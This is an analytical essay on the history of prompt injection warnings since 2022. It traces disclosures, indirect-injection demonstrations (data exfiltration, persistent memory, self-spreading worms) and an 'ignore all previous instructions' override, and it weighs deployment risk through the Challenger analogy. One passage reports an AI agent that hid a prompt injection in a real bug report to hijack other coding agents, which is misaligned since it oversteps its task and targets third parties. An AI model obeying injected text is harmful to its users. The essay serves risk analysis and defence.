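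An accurate number can also mislead if a headline omits the conditions behind it. "Users miss nine in ten attacks" would be a fair summary of the result from Li and colleagues for people who saw only the opening notice. But the researchers chose attacks that almost always worked on the model they used, and put one in every task. Suppose instead that one message in 10,000 carries an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, as in the invented example of the email assistant. If users miss 91.4% of the successful attacks, an unnoticed hijack happens about once in 1.1 million messages. The headline gives the chance that users miss a hijack once it has happened, so a reader who takes it as the chance of being hijacked will greatly overestimate the danger.

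Greater concern doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve requests carelessly may be more likely to have had an incident of their own, or may work in isolated environments where careful review matters less. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports and wasn't specifically about prompt injection, but it gives little reason to expect that stronger warnings alone would change what developers approve.

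## Were the early warnings right, and why were they discounted?

Specialists have warned about prompt injection since 2022. Most said the attack was a nuisance while a model could only talk to its user, but would become dangerous once models read strangers' text and acted on it. Developers have since built such products, and researchers have carried out most of the attacks the specialists described, but large losses have not followed.

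### What the specialists predicted

In the earliest known report of prompt injection, Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security start-up, privately told OpenAI on 3 May 2022 that text typed into GPT-3 could override the developer's instructions. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI confirmed receipt that day and that Preamble sent more examples the next. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) adds that one of the first successful prompts told the model to ignore all previous instructions and content filters. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu work for Preamble, which has a patent on defences, so they have an interest in claiming the discovery. But *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) also credits Cefalu with the first report.

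Preamble's warning applied to GPT-3, which was already on sale. But Preamble kept it confidential until late September, when Cefalu explained in a comment on Schneier on Security (2022) that the attack had become news and people had started using it. Confidential disclosure normally gives a vendor time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. No complete fix arrived, and for more than four months other developers building on GPT-3 could not learn about the problem from Preamble.

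They learned about it in September from Riley Goodside. In one of his examples, the developer's prompt warned GPT-3 that the text to translate might contain instructions meant to trick it and told it to ignore them, but GPT-3 followed them anyway. Willison argued that this was a security exploit and not just "an interesting academic trick". Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks in a structured format, but Brian Mastenbrook found a way around that too.

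Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that his amusement was turning to "genuine concern". He expected any defence that worked 99% of the time to fail, because somebody would find the remaining 1%. The adaptive attacks on published defences have largely proved him right. He also worried that each new version of a model might introduce new vulnerabilities. Developers do have to test every version, but newer models from the leading companies are mostly much harder to attack, as he now acknowledges.

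His hope for a fix like parameterised queries was too optimistic. As a reader pointed out, OpenAI already had a GPT-3 model with separate fields for instructions and data, and injections still worked through the data field.

In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues extended the warning to users who had typed nothing malicious. Before Bing Chat or ChatGPT's plugins came out, they had built a mock assistant with tools for search, email, contacts and memory. The tools returned prepared content and could not reach real systems. Injected instructions made the assistant email copies of them to the user's contacts, fetch new instructions from the attacker, and save the injection in memory so that it took over again in a later session. The researchers didn't measure success rates, but reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

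Greshake and colleagues expected the danger to grow as models acted with more autonomy and less oversight. In a revised version of their paper, which covers GPT-4, they also argued that the attacks were already practical and "might cause immediate harm to users".

Willison gave the clearest statement in April 2023 that the harm from prompt injection depends on what the model can do. An attacker who makes a translation app talk like a pirate does little harm. But developers were starting to connect models to email, search and programs that run code, and he wrote that this turned the attack "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability". In his example, a stranger might use an email to trick a prototype assistant into forwarding its owner's mail.

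In August 2023, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also published a warning, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, by David C. He imagined a bank whose assistant can answer questions and move money. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an instruction hidden in the payment reference. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the reference and sends their money to the attacker. David C thought the flaw might be inherent in language models. He advised companies to treat the models like a product still in beta testing, which a company might not trust with its customers' transactions.

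### How the predictions turned out

The dates below show when researchers first made each attack work on a commercial product. Most come from the collection by Brodt and colleagues.

| Prediction | Made by | First shown on a commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| A web page makes an assistant extract the user's details | Greshake and colleagues | Bing Chat, 2023 |
| An email makes an assistant hand over private data | Greshake and colleagues, Willison | Microsoft 365 Copilot, August 2024 |
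| An instruction survives in the assistant's memory | Greshake and colleagues | ChatGPT, September 2024 |
| A hijacked assistant fetches new orders | Greshake and colleagues | ChatGPT, October 2024 |
| Hidden text corrupts a coding assistant's suggestions | Greshake and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, unreliably in 2023 and with a working backdoor in August 2025 |
| An instruction copies itself from user to user | Greshake and colleagues | Coding assistants, 2025 |
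| A payment reference makes a bank's assistant send money | David C | No case found |

The specialists were therefore mostly right about what would become possible, and some of it took only a year or two. So far they have been much less right about harm. In the clearest confirmed compromise, at Cline in early 2026, an attacker exploited an agent that read strangers' problem reports and could run code. Willison had warned about that combination nearly three years earlier, but the attacker did little with the compromise.

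The prediction that came true most widely is one of the least harmful. In April 2023, Willison imagined shopping sites using hidden text to tell AI models to recommend their product over the competition. Within weeks, the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the passage in *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023) and called such issues "some of the problems to actually worry about". Google's scan of the web later found site owners doing much the same thing.

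**Worms.** No prompt injection is known to have spread by itself among the public. Researchers have built several worms, including Morris II and the one that copies itself between Word documents, but all of them stayed in tests. A simple model of an email worm suggests why there might be none for years and then a sudden outbreak:

new infections per infected user = messages sent × share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant × attack success rate

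Suppose an infected assistant sends the worm to 50 people, 10% of whom use a vulnerable assistant, and the attack works on 10% of those. Each infection then causes 0.5 new ones, and the worm dies out after infecting about two people on average. If 40% use a vulnerable assistant, each infection causes two more, and the tenth round alone infects about 1,000 people. If the success rate then falls to 0.2%, each infection causes only 0.04 new ones. These figures are invented, and a real vendor could block a worm's wording for all its users at once. But the absence of worms so far is weak evidence about what will happen when many more people use the same assistant, and better models can prevent an outbreak without being perfect.

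Willison predicted that coding agents would suffer a security failure in 2026 comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In May, he wrote that it still hadn't happened, and suggested that Google's new assistant, Gemini Spark, could be a candidate if Google hadn't secured it well. In August, he repeated the prediction and said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year". His posts up to 17 September record no such disaster.

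The early warnings also assumed that the attacker would be a person, not an AI agent. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 apparently mistook a real software project for part of the task. According to Willison, it hid a prompt injection in a bug report to trick other people's coding agents. The institute said that attacks on real targets by agents in the exercise failed and, as far as it knew, caused no harm.

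### Why the warnings had little effect at first

Most people who heard about prompt injection in 2022 had good reason to think it was a minor problem. The best-known target was a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. People got it to say that Senator Ted Cruz was the Zodiac Killer and to threaten to overthrow the president. Hackaday (2022) accurately described the attack as a way to make GPT-3 "act incorrectly". When Willison raised the subject the following spring, people often questioned how serious it was.

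Developers who dismissed prompt injection in 2022 were right about the applications they had seen. Their judgement became wrong only as applications changed, which happened gradually. OpenAI introduced plugins in 2023, by late 2024 researchers were attacking an agent that could operate a computer, and coding agents became a frequent target in 2025. In early 2026, the personal assistant OpenClaw had more than 114,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub when it was two months old. A developer could have adopted each new tool without reconsidering the risk.

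The warnings were also easy to misread. A companion NCSC post defines prompt injection as a user creating an input to make a model misbehave. That definition doesn't cover David C's example, in which the bank customer only asked a question. In an interview with RedMonk about the industry's slow response, Willison also mentioned that people often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaks.

Others may have expected the problem to go away. GPT-4 let developers put their instructions in a separate system prompt, which looked like the fix Willison had wanted. He got around it by typing text that imitated the labels of a system message, and GPT-4 answered in pirate English. But a developer who hadn't tested the feature could reasonably have thought OpenAI had solved the problem.

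Repeated alarms may have made people less attentive. There is evidence of this for other hazards. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas with more false alarms. Nobody has measured the effect for prompt injection, and the early warnings weren't false alarms in the same sense, because they were conditional. But a reader who forgot the condition would have heard for years that something terrible could happen without seeing it happen.

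Inaccurate reporting probably made the early warnings easier to dismiss. In April 2023, Willison wrote that he had never seen a defence "guaranteed to work 100% of the time", but VentureBeat reported that he had demonstrated an attack with that guarantee. Readers of that report who tried a few injections and saw one fail would have had reason to think he was exaggerating.

However, not everyone ignored the warnings. IDM's *AI chatbot warning from UK cyber security agency* and Computer Weekly both repeated David C's comparison with beta software. In 2023, OpenAI ran ChatGPT's browsing and code tools separately from its other plugins, which Willison presumed was to prevent attacks that combine them. If such precautions prevented early disasters, they also made the warnings look less accurate than they were.

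### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Willison's comparison with Challenger is about how organisations learn to accept a danger. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets had let hot gas escape. Engineers had known for years that these rings sometimes came back damaged. The design didn't allow for any damage, but each shuttle had returned safely. Engineers and managers studied each case, decided that the damage was within a safety margin, and continued the flights.

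The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that each decision looked reasonable given the ones before it. Many people had believed that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. Their data were incomplete, and NASA had accepted damaged rings on earlier flights. NASA managers challenged the recommendation to delay, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers.

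Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay that Willison discussed in December 2025. Rehberger argues that companies treat language models' output as reliable although they know it isn't, especially when an attacker can influence it. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax their precautions or stop having people check what the model does. They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

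The Challenger accident shows that a clean safety record can be weak evidence of low risk. Before the accident in 1986, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate, reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. Twenty-four successes were almost certain if the managers were right, and still 79% likely (0.99^24) if the engineers were. The record was almost useless for deciding between the two estimates, even though they differed by a factor of 1,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

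A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent, because every launch put some stress on the rings, but an agent's defences are tested only when somebody attacks. If an assistant has read a million harmless emails, that suggests attacks are rare but doesn't show that the assistant would resist one. Attackers can also quickly change their behaviour in response to what an agent can access.

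In Vaughan's account, NASA had repeated physical evidence that the joint was not working as designed, as well as a lack of accidents. The closest equivalent for prompt injection is the long series of demonstrations. A researcher shows that an assistant leaks data, the vendor closes that route, no victim comes forward, and everyone carries on. Each fix is a real change, unlike a decision to fly again with the same joint. But a company that sees this often enough may come to treat successful attacks as routine maintenance rather than as evidence about its design.

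Rehberger's essay is an argument, not a study of how AI companies made decisions. Vaughan worked from a large archive of NASA documents and interviews, and nobody has published anything comparable on prompt injection. To establish normalisation of deviance, a researcher would need to show that a company had a safety standard and relaxed it because nothing had gone wrong.

Claude Code's Auto Mode shows why this is hard to judge from outside. In mid-2026, Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company used the mode, and Anthropic's Cat Wu said that they had "pretty much mitigated every attack". The company then made it the default. Replacing human approval looks like the kind of relaxation that Rehberger describes. But Anthropic had tested both people and the software, and people missed far more of the dangerous commands than the software did, so it had a better reason for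 the change than a lack of past incidents. Still, Rehberger found his attack on Auto Mode within weeks of the company's announcement, so Anthropic may have relied too much on its tests.

### How long SQL injection took

SQL injection, which David C cites as a precedent, dates from December 1998, when Jeff Forristal, writing as Rain Forest Puppy, described the technique in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. He reported that a colleague had already told Microsoft about it, which didn't consider it a problem. Attacks peaked about 12 years later, around 2010. In 2009, American prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez and two others with using SQL injection to break into companies' networks and steal more than 130 million card numbers.

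David C has presented this history as a warning, but in August 2023 he mentioned SQL injection only as a well-understood attack that had become much less common.

Prompt injection has been public for four years. SQL injection reached the same point at the end of 2002, four years after Forristal's article and long before it peaked. Someone who had concluded then that the danger was exaggerated would have been badly wrong. The damage depended on what developers later put within reach of the flaw, such as stored card numbers, and the same is true of language models.

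But the comparison with SQL injection doesn't show that a wave of prompt injection is coming. People choose SQL injection as the precedent because it caused a decade of breaches, which most newly discovered flaws never do. Prompt injection has no complete fix, but partial fixes can spread faster than the fixes for SQL injection did. Every website's developer had to repair their own code, while a model's developer can make millions of assistants more resistant with one update.

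### The case for having deployed anyway

Companies that released agents despite the warnings may have judged well. As an invented example, suppose an email assistant saves its user 20 hours a year, worth $25 an hour, and a successful attack costs the user $10,000. Someone who read Willison's post in April 2023 and avoided such assistants until October 2026 would have given up about $1,750 worth of time. Avoiding them was the better choice only if the chance of a successful attack over those three and a half years was above 17.5%. Nothing in the public record suggests that ordinary users faced a risk near that high, even if most attacks went unreported.

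The calculation is less favourable if one attack could hit many users at once, or if the losses fall on people who never chose to use the assistant. It also compares using an assistant with not using one, but the specialists mostly recommended something in between. In 2023, Willison suggested that an assistant should show the user an email before sending it, and David C advised companies to make sure they could accept the worst thing an application was permitted to do. A company could have followed either suggestion and still released a useful product.

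Hindsight can make both the people who gave early warnings and the companies that discounted them look wiser than they were. People still read Goodside and Willison because prompt injection became important, and have forgotten most warnings about flaws that didn't. Counting everything an early warning covered, including the parts that didn't come true, helps correct for this. Greshake and colleagues also described governments planting text to unmask journalists, hidden instructions that keep a newspaper out of search answers, and automated defamation. No confirmed case of any of these has turned up. Similarly, the lack of large losses doesn't prove that every company that deployed agents had good reasons. Companies that expected attackers to find little profit in prompt injection judged well, but any that thought a filter had solved the problem were lucky.

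Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, makes a more general objection to security warnings in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). A break-in proves that a system's defences are insufficient, but no number of years without one can prove that the system is secure, because an attack might still succeed later. This means nobody can refute the claim that a particular defence is necessary, since a company that goes without it and suffers no harm may only have been lucky. Herley concludes that security advice tends to accumulate, because experts learn when they have recommended too little but not when they have recommended too much.

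The claim that any agent with Willison's lethal trifecta is insecure is hard to disprove. A successful attack on such an agent seems to confirm it, and if no attack occurs, its defenders can say that nobody has tried hard enough. The claim may still be true, and researchers have supported it by breaking many such agents. But a company deciding whether to give up a useful product also needs to know how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, and claims about those can be tested.

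Neither Willison's 2023 post nor David C's gave a year by which serious harm should occur, so four years without it don't prove either of them wrong. Willison's prediction of a "Challenger disaster" is easier to test because it has a deadline, the end of 2026, although he hasn't specified how much damage would count. The compromise at Cline evidently wasn't enough, since he was still waiting for the disaster months later. If nothing worse happens by the deadline, his forecast will have failed, but coding agents could still be as vulnerable as he says.
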